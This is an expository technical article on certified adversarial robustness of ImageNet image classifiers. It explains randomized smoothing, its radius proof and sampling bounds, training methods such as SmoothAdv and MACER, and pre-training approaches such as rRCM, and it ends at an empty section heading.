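# Certified robustness on ImageNet with pre-trained models

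## What a robustness certificate is and how randomized smoothing produces one

Certified robustness is the study of classifiers whose predictions come with a mathematical guarantee of stability. For a given image, the guarantee is that no change smaller than a certain distance can alter the predicted class. Researchers developed such guarantees because ordinary neural networks are known to be easy to fool. An attacker can take a photograph that a network classifies correctly, change its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and get a wrong answer. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. Adversarial examples are easy to find. As Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, attackers typically use the same kind of gradient descent that trains the network, but adjust the pixels instead of the network's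 weights.

The usual large-scale test for this work is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Classifiers normally take the photographs at 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, so each image is 150,528 numbers, here scaled between 0 and 1. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly; random guessing would reach 0.1%. For years the available guarantees covered only about half of ImageNet's test images, even for small perturbations. The share rose well above that once researchers began building on large models that others had already trained.

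Most certificates on ImageNet define a "small" change by its ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's 150,528 numbers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain that a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Spread evenly over the whole image, it changes every number by about two-thirds of a level. Papers most often quote a radius of 0.5. Even at that radius, modern classifiers without a defence often have an accuracy near zero, according to Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*.

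### Why surviving known attacks proves little

The early defences were empirical. Their designers trained or modified a network, ran existing attacks against it, and reported how often it withstood them. Later attacks broke many of these defences. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) describes two cases. One group proposed distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of another network, but a later attack broke it. Another group argued that adversarial examples would rarely work in the physical world, because even slight camera movements rotate and rescale the picture. Attackers then developed perturbations that survive rotation and rescaling.

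*Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) describes a more general reason why some defences failed. These defences hid or scrambled the gradient that standard attacks follow. The attacks then failed, but the adversarial examples still existed, and an attacker could find them with a method designed to get around the particular defence.

Adversarial training has held up better. It searches for adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training set, and Delattre and Cao still treat it as the benchmark for robust training. But it has the same logical gap. Cohen and colleagues point out that when an attack on such a network fails, we learn only that this particular attack found no adversarial example. The perturbations with norm below 0.5 form a ball in 150,528 dimensions, which is too large for any search to cover.

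A certificate closes that gap because it is a proof about every point in the ball, regardless of how an attacker searches it. The certified radius of an image is the perturbation size up to which the proof holds. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is clean accuracy, and it cannot rise as r grows.

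Both conditions in that definition matter because a stable prediction can be wrong. A certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest image with a different predicted class. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that outputs the same class for every input, so all its predictions are certified but its accuracy is very low. Test sets have labels, so researchers can count only the images whose predictions are both stable and correct. In deployment the labels are unknown, and even an image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate.

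Exact methods determine whether any perturbation within a given radius of an image changes the network's classification. As of 2019, Cohen and colleagues found none that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, which is far too small for ImageNet. Conservative methods either certify a prediction or decline to, and they sometimes decline when the prediction is stable. Some of them produce deterministic certificates from a Lipschitz bound, an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input, but in 2019 those bounds were very loose for expressive networks. Randomized smoothing was the method that scaled to ImageNet, because it does not require analysing the network.

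### Noise as a source of guarantees

The first certified classifier on ImageNet came from an idea borrowed from data protection. Differential privacy is a framework for adding randomness to computations on a database, so that changing one record can shift the distribution of the output only by a limited amount. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, inserts a layer of random noise into the network, runs the network many times and averages the scores for each class. The privacy guarantee then limits how far any average score can move when an attacker perturbs the image by up to a chosen size: it can grow by at most a factor e^ε plus a small constant s. In the worst case the top class loses that much while a rival gains that much, so the prediction is safe whenever

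top score > e^(2ε) × (best rival score) + (1 + e^ε) × s.

PixelDP made no assumptions about the network's architecture after the noise layer, so it could handle a network of ImageNet size. Its ImageNet results were modest, with 33% clean accuracy and 16% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 in the comparison compiled by Carlini and colleagues.

The weakness was partly mathematical. The inequality from differential privacy is loose, so the noisy classifier is always more robust than the inequality shows. Li and colleagues used information theory to prove a stronger guarantee, though still not the best possible one. Cohen and colleagues then proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise, and with it they reported 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 67% clean accuracy. The jump from 16% to 49% doesn't measure the effect of the better theorem alone, because they used a ResNet-50 and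 PixelDP used an Inception network. The name "randomized smoothing" now usually refers to their version, and nearly every method that later work combines with pre-trained models is based on it.

The construction starts from any classifier f, which takes the name of base classifier. Given an image x:

1. Make many copies of x and add independent Gaussian noise to every number in each copy. The standard deviation of the noise is the noise level σ.
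2. Run f on each noisy copy and record the class it outputs.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

The majority vote is itself a classifier, the smoothed classifier g. Formally, g(x) is the class c for which the probability of f(x + noise) = c is highest. Let p be a lower bound on the probability of that top class. If p exceeds one half, the prediction of g cannot change under any perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

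R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the distribution lies. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1 at about 0.84 and 2 at about 0.977. The theorem has a more general form, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the top class and p_B is an upper bound on that of the runner-up. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set p_B = 1 − p_A, which gives the shorter formula. This loses little because, as they found, most of the votes outside the top class go to a single other class.

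### Why the radius holds

The formula includes neither the network's weights nor its depth. It looks almost too simple, so the proof is worth following.

For a fixed perturbation δ, adding noise to x produces a cloud of points centred on x, and adding noise to x + δ produces the same cloud shifted by δ. We know only that f assigns the top class to at least a share p of the first cloud, so we need to find the smallest share of the shifted cloud that f could assign to that class.

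Among all base classifiers that give the top class a share p of the Gaussian cloud around x, the worst case is the one that gives it the smallest share of the cloud around x + δ. That classifier assigns the top class to the points where the shifted cloud's density is lowest relative to the original's. Because the two clouds have equal width, this ratio depends only on a point's position along δ, and it is lowest for the points farthest in the direction opposite to δ. The worst-case classifier therefore divides the space with a plane perpendicular to δ, assigning the top class to everything behind the plane and another class to everything beyond it. This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best test for telling two distributions apart.

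What remains is one-dimensional. Along the direction of δ the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ, and for a share p of it to lie behind the plane, the plane must stand at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the centre of the cloud by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, brings it closer to the plane, and the top class's share drops to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

That share stays above one half exactly when the centre has not reached the plane, that is, when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Every real base classifier does at least as well as the opponent's, so the bound holds for all of them.

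This is also why the noise can be much larger than the radius one hopes to certify. At σ = 0.25, the noise vector added to each ImageNet copy has a length of about 97, some 200 times a radius of 0.5. Almost all of that length is perpendicular to δ. Along δ, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, so a perturbation of 0.5 is two standard deviations.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without more information about the base classifier. For any perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier with a flat decision boundary has the same vote shares at x but a different majority at x + δ. A particular network may be more robust than its certificate. They constructed an artificial base classifier whose smoothed version predicts the same class everywhere, even though the formula gives a radius arbitrarily close to zero. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower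 bound on the smoothed classifier's accuracy under the worst attack of a given size.

### Counting votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, because that would require the network's output on every possible noisy copy of the input. Cohen and colleagues instead estimate it by sampling, and later work has kept their procedure almost unchanged. The procedure draws a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and takes the most frequent class as its guess. It then draws a new, much larger batch, counts how many copies receive that class, and turns the count into a lower confidence bound on p. The batches have to be separate because reusing the first one would tend to overestimate p. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), with the bound in place of p. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as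 a failure.

The confidence bound fails when it overestimates the top class's probability. Researchers usually set the failure probability, α, to 0.001, so with probability at least 99.9% the procedure either abstains or returns a radius that holds. As Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, a confidence interval controls how often the procedure errs over its random draws, but does not guarantee any individual result after the draws are made.

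Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, so that number makes a useful worked example. Suppose all 10,000 copies receive the same class. It does not follow that p = 1, because a class with a true probability of 0.9999 would often produce a clean sweep too. The bound asks for the smallest probability under which a clean sweep would still have a chance of at least α. With n copies that chance is pⁿ, so the bound is p = α^(1/n). For n = 10,000 and α = 0.001,

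p = 0.001^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.9993, and Φ⁻¹(0.9993) ≈ 3.2.

If the classifier gives all 10,000 noisy copies of an image the same label, the certified radius is about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25, 1.6 for σ = 0.5 and 3.2 for σ = 1.0. These are the largest radii possible with 10,000 copies, so at σ = 0.25 every classifier has zero certified accuracy at radius 1.0.

The following radii are for votes that are not unanimous, again with α = 0.001. The bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard confidence interval for a proportion.

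| Votes for the top class, of 10,000 | Lower bound p | R at σ = 0.25 | R at σ = 0.5 | R at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 9,990 | 0.9976 | 0.70 | 1.41 | 2.82 |
| 9,900 | 0.9865 | 0.55 | 1.11 | 2.21 |
| 9,000 | 0.890 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.23 |
| 6,000 | 0.585 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 5,100 | 0.495 | abstains | abstains | abstains |

The radius is very sensitive to the top class's share of the votes when that share is close to 100%. A base classifier that errs on only one noisy copy in a hundred loses almost a third of the maximum radius. At the low end, a class can have a clear majority of the votes and still get a radius close to zero.

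Taking more samples raises the maximum radius slowly. With 100,000 copies, the number Cohen and colleagues used in their experiments, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of about 3.8σ instead of 3.2σ, and a radius of 4σ would take more than 200,000 unanimous copies. Because of this sampling limit, the curves in papers on smoothing decline gently as the radius grows and then drop straight to zero. Statisticians have since found ways to soften the drop.

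Classifying an image without certifying it takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues check only that the leading class beats the runner-up by a statistically significant margin, and the classifier abstains if it doesn't. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The certificate rules out a change in the majority class over all possible noise, but it doesn't rule out an abstention. An attacker's perturbation just inside the certified radius may push the vote close to a tie, and the sampled classifier will then often abstain.

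### Choosing the noise level

Since R is proportional to σ, it might seem best to use as much noise as possible. The table of vote counts shows the appeal. To certify radius 0.5, the top class needs a probability of 97.7% at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5, and only 69.1% at σ = 1.0. But noise also destroys the content of the picture, and the base classifier's vote shares fall as σ rises. Which effect wins is an empirical matter. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 for each noise level and certified 500 ImageNet test images with 100,000 copies each:

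| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 23 points. At each radius in the table, the best result comes from the smallest noise level that can certify that radius. For example, the classifier with σ = 0.5 certifies more images than the one with σ = 1.0 at radii of 1.0 and 1.5, but it can't certify radii above about 1.9. In these results, extra noise mainly allows larger radii to be certified, and it never raises the share of images certified at a radius that a classifier with less noise can already handle.

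Papers commonly run the same three noise levels as the table and report the best figure among them for each radius. Published certified accuracies of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0 therefore come from three different classifiers, with clean accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44%. Anyone who deploys one of them has to choose a single row of the table and cannot get all three certified accuracies at once.

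Image resolution also affects the trade-off. A large picture remains recognisable under noise that would ruin a small one, because neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information and averaging them reduces the noise. Cohen and colleagues showed that averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so a smoothed classifier for small images can be turned into one for images with twice the width and height that makes the same predictions at twice the radius. A radius of 0.5 is therefore a weaker requirement for a 224 × 224 photograph than for a thumbnail.

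### Why an ordinary classifier fails under noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, but it doesn't guarantee that the vote picks the correct class. For a correct prediction with a useful radius, f has to recognise the object in nearly every noisy copy, and a network with ordinary training cannot do that. Gaussian noise in so many dimensions almost always moves an image far from the original, so noisy copies and natural photographs occupy practically separate regions of image space. The training set contains only natural photographs.

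*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured how a ResNet-50 with standard ImageNet training performs when it is smoothed without any adaptation. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 12%, and its certified accuracy was 4% at radius 0.5 and zero at radius 1.0. In the same comparison, a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 52% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. (Cohen and colleagues' own figure for that setting is 49%.) On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, the accuracy of an unadapted network fell to about 10%, the level of guessing.

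Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by adding Gaussian noise to the training images, at the same σ they later used for the vote. This works, but it requires training a new network for every noise level and rules out using existing classifiers directly. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) identifies this as the practical obstacle to smoothing pre-trained classifiers. Salman and colleagues proposed leaving the classifier unchanged and putting a denoiser in front of it, a second network that removes the noise from each copy before classification. The denoiser and classifier together serve as the base classifier f, so the theorem applies to the pair without modification.

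Existing classifiers are attractive because they have already had so much training. Pre-training means training a model on a large general dataset before using or adapting it for a specific task. Fine-tuning is further training on data for that task, which in this field often means noisy or denoised images. One of the classifiers that Carlini and colleagues used was a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger relative of ImageNet, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, where it reached 97.9% clean accuracy. An off-the-shelf model is a published pre-trained model used with its weights unchanged. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used BEiT large, an off-the-shelf model with 305 million parameters and 88.6% clean accuracy without smoothing. The noise-trained ResNet-50 at σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy.

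## Training and pre-training the classifier on noisy images

The most direct way to make a network recognise noisy images is to train it on them, which is called noise augmentation. Cohen and colleagues adopted this method from Lecuyer and colleagues. It changes only the training images and keeps the usual cross-entropy loss, −log of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Its certified accuracies on ImageNet, 49% at radius 0.5 and 19% at radius 2.0, are the baseline for later training methods.

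In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) reported that training with noise augmentation took 54 hours on four GPUs for a single noise level. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes randomized smoothing's dependence on special training as a limitation, because it adds training time and reduces clean accuracy.

This training also rewards accuracy over all noisy copies, whereas an image's certificate depends on the share of its own copies that are classified correctly. Suppose a base classifier labels 80% of all noisy copies of ten images correctly. If it gets every copy right for eight images and every copy wrong for the other two, the eight images have a radius of about 3.2σ (with 10,000 copies per image), and certified accuracy at radius σ is 80%. If it instead gets 80% of the copies right for each image, every radius is at most 0.84σ,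 and certified accuracy at radius σ is zero. Cohen and colleagues suspected that a better training scheme was possible, perhaps one that aimed at certified accuracy for a chosen radius.

### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training to the procedure. Ordinary adversarial training attacks the network itself, but in randomized smoothing the majority vote has to withstand the attacker. Their method, SmoothAdv, therefore looks for perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier.

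A vote count is awkward to attack with gradient descent, because tiny changes to the image usually leave every vote as it was. Salman and colleagues replaced the votes with probabilities. Let F(x)_y be the probability that the network assigns to class y for image x, and let E denote the average over Gaussian noise. For an image x with correct label y, the attack looks for an image x′ within distance ε of x that maximises

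−log E[F(x′ + noise)_y].

In other words, it is designed to lower the average probability of the correct class. Cohen and colleagues had earlier tried a very similar objective, E[−log F(x′ + noise)_y], and found that it produced weak attacks. The two objectives differ only in whether the logarithm is taken before or after averaging, but this matters a lot. For example, a perturbation might lower the correct class's probability to one in a million on a tenth of the noisy copies and leave it at 0.9 on the rest. The average loss is then about 1.48, but the average probability is still 0.81, so the smoothed classifier is hardly affected. Another perturbation that lowers the probability to 0.4 on every copy brings the smoothed classifier close to an error or causes one, but its average loss is only 0.92, so the earlier objective ranks it below the first.

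The average over all possible noise has no formula for a neural network, so SmoothAdv estimates its gradient from m noise vectors δ₁, …, δ_m:

gradient of −log( (1/m) × [F(x′ + δ₁)_y + … + F(x′ + δ_m)_y] ).

The estimate is biased for small m and approaches the true gradient as m grows. Each attack step requires running the network m times. When Salman and colleagues attacked the earlier noise-trained CIFAR-10 models, an attack with m = 1 was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier. Attacks grew stronger as m increased, up to about m = 128. They also tried an unbiased estimator that doesn't need the network's gradients, but its attacks were weak, probably because the estimates varied too much.

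For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw m noise vectors.
2. Starting from the image, take a few attack steps, estimating the gradient from the same m vectors each time and staying within distance ε.
3. Add those m vectors to the resulting adversarial image, and train the network to give all m copies the original label.

On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues limited computation by using m = 1 and only one or two attack steps. With a single noise vector there is nothing to average, so the two objectives above give the same gradient estimate, and the choice between them can't explain the ImageNet gains. The remaining candidate is that the attack works on an already noisy image and the network then trains on that same noise. There is some evidence that this helps by itself. On CIFAR-10, also with m = 1, SmoothAdv certified more images overall than a variant that attacked the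 noise-free image and added noise afterwards.

With the same ResNet-50 architecture and certification procedure, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0 and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5. The improvement was between 7 and 11 points at all seven radii tested. Adversarial training is a heuristic, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, which depend only on the trained network's predictions on noisy images. The results also apply to another common measure of perturbation size, the largest change to any number in the image. An ℓ2 radius of about 1.5 covers every change of at most one brightness level per number, and SmoothAdv certified 38.2% of images against such changes, compared with 28.6% for noise augmentation.

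Clean accuracy fell from 67% to 65% for the classifiers with the best results at radius 0.5. At σ = 0.25, raising the attack size ε from 0.5 to 4.0 in one version of the attack lowered clean accuracy from 63% to 49% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 54% to 45%, so ε has to be chosen with care. The published figures are the best at each radius among 24 combinations of attack, σ and ε, all certified on the same 500 images. This gives SmoothAdv a slight advantage over the baseline, which has only three models. With 500 images the standard error is about two points, so gains of 7 points or more are too large to be explained by selection.

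### Training for the radius itself

The attack steps make SmoothAdv slow. In the timings by Zhai and colleagues, it took 193 hours to train one ImageNet network that needed 54 hours with noise augmentation. Their own method, MACER (short for maximising the certified radius), does without attacks and puts the radius directly into the loss. It runs the network on a few noisy copies of each image (two on ImageNet), averages the probabilities, and computes a radius R from the smoothing formula. The loss is

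−log(average probability of the correct class) + λ × max(target − R, 0),

where λ sets the weight of the radius, and the second term applies only to images that the averaged prediction classifies correctly. MACER uses probabilities because vote counts have no useful gradient. The cut-off at a target radius is there for numerical reasons. Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep near 0 and 1, so a loss that kept rewarding larger radii would produce exploding gradients.

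MACER took 118 hours to train and matched or beat SmoothAdv on average certified radius at all three noise levels, though only narrowly (1.008 against 1.003 at σ = 1.0). The two methods differed more at individual radii. At σ = 0.5, MACER had 64% clean accuracy, compared with 54% for the SmoothAdv model in the comparison and 57% for noise augmentation. At σ = 1.0 and radius 2.5, MACER certified 18% of images, while SmoothAdv certified 25%.

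Two other methods change the loss in simpler ways. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) adds a penalty when the network gives different predictions for noisy copies of the same image, which targets the mismatch in the ten-image example. Smoothed classifiers are also often overconfident about adversarial examples far from the original image. To address this, *SmoothMix* (2021) blends each training image with such an example and blends the correct label with a uniform distribution over all classes, so the network learns to become less certain as the image moves toward the adversarial example.

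The table gives the best figure for each method at each radius. The rows for consistency regularization and SmoothMix come from a comparison in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025), which took the SmoothMix figures from another paper.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
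| Noise augmentation | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 15% |
| SmoothAdv | 67% | 56% | 45% | 38% | 28% | 26% |
| MACER | 68% | 57% | 43% | 31% | 25% | 18% |
| Consistency regularization | 55% | 50% | 44% | 34% | 24% | 21% |
| SmoothMix | 55% | 50% | 43% | 38% | 26% | 24% |

Later papers often quote SmoothAdv results that are one or two points lower at radii of 1.0 and above, because a more detailed table in the original paper gives lower figures than its summary. Consistency regularization and SmoothMix both have 55% clean accuracy, close to what noise augmentation reaches at σ = 0.5, so their weaker results at small radii may be due more to the noise levels tested than to the methods.

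All four alternatives beat noise augmentation at every radius from 0.5 up, but none exceeds 57% at radius 0.5. An ensemble of noise-trained networks in the comparison by Lei and colleagues also reached only 57%. A better loss added about eight points at this radius, and further progress seemed to require changing something other than the loss.

### Stacking pre-training and extra data, on CIFAR-10

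Using more data was one possible way to raise certified accuracy. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) showed that networks pre-trained on a shrunken version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 withstood attacks better than earlier defences did. It tested the networks against known attacks but did not certify their robustness. In the same year, Carmon and colleagues reported that unlabelled images also help. Salman and colleagues tested whether adding pre-training and unlabelled images to SmoothAdv would raise certified accuracy.

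This early experiment combined certification with pre-training, but its target was CIFAR-10, whose images measure only 32 × 32 pixels. ImageNet served only as pre-training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the same additions would affect certified accuracy on ImageNet itself.

Salman and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-110 networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, one network for each of 16 combinations of σ and ε. They used SmoothAdv, which trains on noisy adversarial images. They then replaced the 1,000-class output layer with a ten-class one and fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, again with SmoothAdv.

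For self-training, they used 500,000 unlabelled images. A standard network trained on CIFAR-10 predicted a label for each, and they then trained with SmoothAdv on a random mixture of real and predicted labels. To combine the two additions, they fine-tuned the pre-trained networks with self-training.

The table shows certified accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set, with the best model chosen for each radius. The brackets in the SmoothAdv column give the gain in points over noise augmentation, and those in the last three columns give the change relative to SmoothAdv alone.

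| Radius | Noise augmentation | SmoothAdv | SmoothAdv with pre-training | SmoothAdv with self-training | SmoothAdv with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% (+12) | 80% (+7) | 80% (+7) | 81% (+8) |
| 0.50 | 43% | 58% (+15) | 62% (+4) | 63% (+5) | 63% (+5) |
| 0.75 | 32% | 48% (+16) | 52% (+4) | 52% (+4) | 52% (+4) |
| 1.00 | 22% | 38% (+16) | 38% (0) | 40% (+2) | 37% (−1) |
| 1.25 | 17% | 33% (+16) | 34% (+1) | 34% (+1) | 33% (0) |
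| 1.50 | 13% | 29% (+16) | 30% (+1) | 29% (0) | 29% (0) |
| 1.75 | 10% | 24% (+14) | 25% (+1) | 25% (+1) | 25% (+1) |
| 2.00 | 7% | 18% (+11) | 19% (+1) | 19% (+1) | 18% (0) |
| 2.25 | 4% | 16% (+12) | 16% (0) | 17% (+1) | 16% (0) |

Adversarial training accounted for most of the improvement in certified accuracy at every radius. Pre-training added 7 points at radius 0.25, 4 points at 0.5 and 0.75, and almost nothing at larger radii. Self-training followed nearly the same pattern. The test set has 10,000 images, so the standard error is about half a point and differences of one point mean little. Clean accuracy also rose at small radii. The best models for radius 0.25 had 85% clean accuracy with SmoothAdv alone and 90% with either pre-training or self-training added. A plausible explanation is that extra data helps a network recognise objects under light noise, but the heavier noise used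 for larger radii destroys too much of a 32 × 32 picture for more training images to make up for it.

Combining pre-training with self-training helped little, if at all. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination gained one point at radius 0.25, nothing at 0.5 and 0.75, and lost three points at 1.0. Perhaps the two methods provide much the same benefit, since each mainly gives the network more images to learn from. However, Salman and colleagues tried up to eight noise vectors per image when fine-tuning with pre-training alone, but only one with self-training, whether alone or combined. More noise vectors tended to give better certificates in their other experiments, so the combination may have been slightly undertrained. Still, these results don't support adding up the gains from separate improvements.

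### Pre-training designed for noise

In that experiment, pre-training used the same kind of task on a different dataset. Another option is to design a pre-training task that makes the network stable under noise. *RUSH* (2022) took a step toward this with contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to produce similar outputs for two versions of one image and different outputs for different images. It applied smoothing noise in both pre-training and fine-tuning, but its robustness results measure resistance to attacks.

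Lei and colleagues developed the idea for certification on ImageNet. Their Robust Representation Consistency Model (rRCM) is based on an idea from diffusion models, which generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. In one formulation the steps are deterministic, so every noisy point lies on exactly one path, which leads to one clean image. If a network produced the same output everywhere along a path, noise would no longer change that output.

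Pre-training teaches the network this between neighbouring points:

1. Take a training image x, a noise vector ε and two adjacent noise levels t₁ and t₂, from a schedule that runs from almost no noise up to a standard deviation of 80.
2. Form two noisy versions, x + t₁ε and x + t₂ε. They share the same noise vector and differ only in its strength.
3. Run both through a vision transformer, which also receives the noise level as an input, and scale the two output vectors, u and v, to length one.
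4. Adjust the network so that u is closer to v than to the vectors from the other images in the batch.

For image i, the loss in the last step is

−log( exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ),

where uᵢ·vⱼ measures the similarity of two vectors, the sum runs over all images in the batch, and τ is a constant set to 0.2. The network never has to match a very noisy image with a clean one directly, because a chain of small steps connects them. When Lei and colleagues tried direct matching on CIFAR-10, the results were worse, and they deteriorated as the gap in noise grew. A second loss applies ordinary contrastive learning to clean images that differ in cropping and colour. Without it, the network tended to settle for trivial representations.

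The idea behind rRCM comes from diffusion models, but it borrows only their noise schedule and doesn't contain a diffusion model. Pre-training uses no images beyond ImageNet, so any benefit comes from the task and the amount of training. The training is long, with 600,000 steps on batches of 4,096 images, or roughly 1,900 passes through ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million photographs.

To test what the network had learned by this point, Lei and colleagues froze it and trained only a linear output layer, using only clean images. The resulting classifier correctly classified 73% of images without noise, 65% with noise at σ = 0.25, 56% at σ = 0.5 and 45% at σ = 1.0. By comparison, a ResNet-50 with standard training had 12% clean accuracy once it was smoothed.

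Fine-tuning then adapts the whole network to one noise level at a time, for 150 epochs. The loss, taken from consistency regularization, combines cross-entropy on the correct label, a penalty for disagreement between two noisy copies of an image, and a small penalty for unconfident predictions. The two copies now have independent noise, as they do in certification. Lei and colleagues report that a vision transformer was hard to train from scratch with this loss, but converged smoothly after their pre-training.

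Their main comparison is with methods that run a diffusion model on every noisy copy. Diffusion denoised smoothing (DDS) removes the noise in one step and classifies the result. DensePure uses several denoising steps and takes a vote over repeated runs. DiffSmooth denoises once, then takes a vote over several copies of the result, each with a little fresh noise added. The times below are for certifying one ImageNet image on the same type of GPU.

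| Method | Noisy copies | Time per image | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 28.0% | 21.2% | 17.2% |
| DensePure, 5 votes | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 77.8% | 64.6% | 38.4% | 23.0% | 18.4% | 14.0% |
| DiffSmooth, 15 votes | 10,000 | 5 min 35 s | 69.8% | 62.2% | 36.4% | 28.2% | 21.6% | 19.2% |
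| rRCM, 90 million parameters | 10,000 | 6 s | 76.6% | 62.6% | 45.2% | 33.8% | 27.0% | 22.0% |
| rRCM, 177 million parameters | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 25.0% |

rRCM's clearest advantage is speed. With equal numbers of noisy copies, the smaller rRCM is almost 40 times faster than DDS and more than 500 times faster than DensePure, because it needs only one pass through one network per copy. Its accuracy is about the same as that of the diffusion methods at radius 0.5 and higher from radius 1.0 on. The larger rRCM extends the lead to around ten points at radii 1.0 to 2.0. It used ten times as many copies, but that explains little of the gain, since the same increase improved the smaller model's accuracy by at most one point.

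However, the comparison has two limits. Lei and colleagues ran the diffusion methods themselves, pairing DDS and DensePure with a classifier that has 81.35% clean accuracy and is the same size as the smaller rRCM. This is a fair comparison at a fixed classifier size, but the appeal of DDS is that it can use a much stronger classifier, such as the BEiT large model with 88.6% clean accuracy that Carlini and colleagues used, and the table doesn't cover that case. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training on ImageNet, because rRCM differs from the older noise-trained networks in architecture and size as well. The closest thing to a controlled test is on CIFAR-10, where rRCM was compared with a network of the same size that had standard contrastive pre-training on noisy images and the same fine-tuning. That network certified far fewer images than rRCM at every radius.

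Fine-tuning at a high noise level carried over to lower ones. The larger rRCM, fine-tuned at σ = 1.0 and certified at σ = 0.5, reached 48.6% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 and 40.0% at radius 1.5, compared with 51.2% and 40.0% when fine-tuned at σ = 0.5. A single network could therefore serve several noise levels, though at σ = 0.25 the mismatch lowered clean accuracy by almost ten points. Fine-tuning at low noise carried over poorly to higher noise. When the same model was fine-tuned at σ = 0.25 and run at σ = 1.0, its clean accuracy was 50.2%, against 57.2% with matched noise, and its certified accuracy at radius 2.5 was 13.8% instead of 25.0%.

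Older methods still certify more images than rRCM at some radii. On ImageNet, the SmoothAdv ResNet-50 from 2019 certifies 38% of images at radius 1.5 and 26% at radius 2.5, compared with 34.8% and 22.6% for the smaller rRCM, even with 100,000 noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, rRCM reaches 73.4% at radius 0.25 and 61.4% at 0.5, below the 80% and 63% of SmoothAdv with self-training, which used half a million extra training images. rRCM is fine-tuned without adversarial examples, so these results don't show how much SmoothAdv would add to a network pre-trained this way.

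## Putting a pre-trained denoiser in front of a pre-trained classifier

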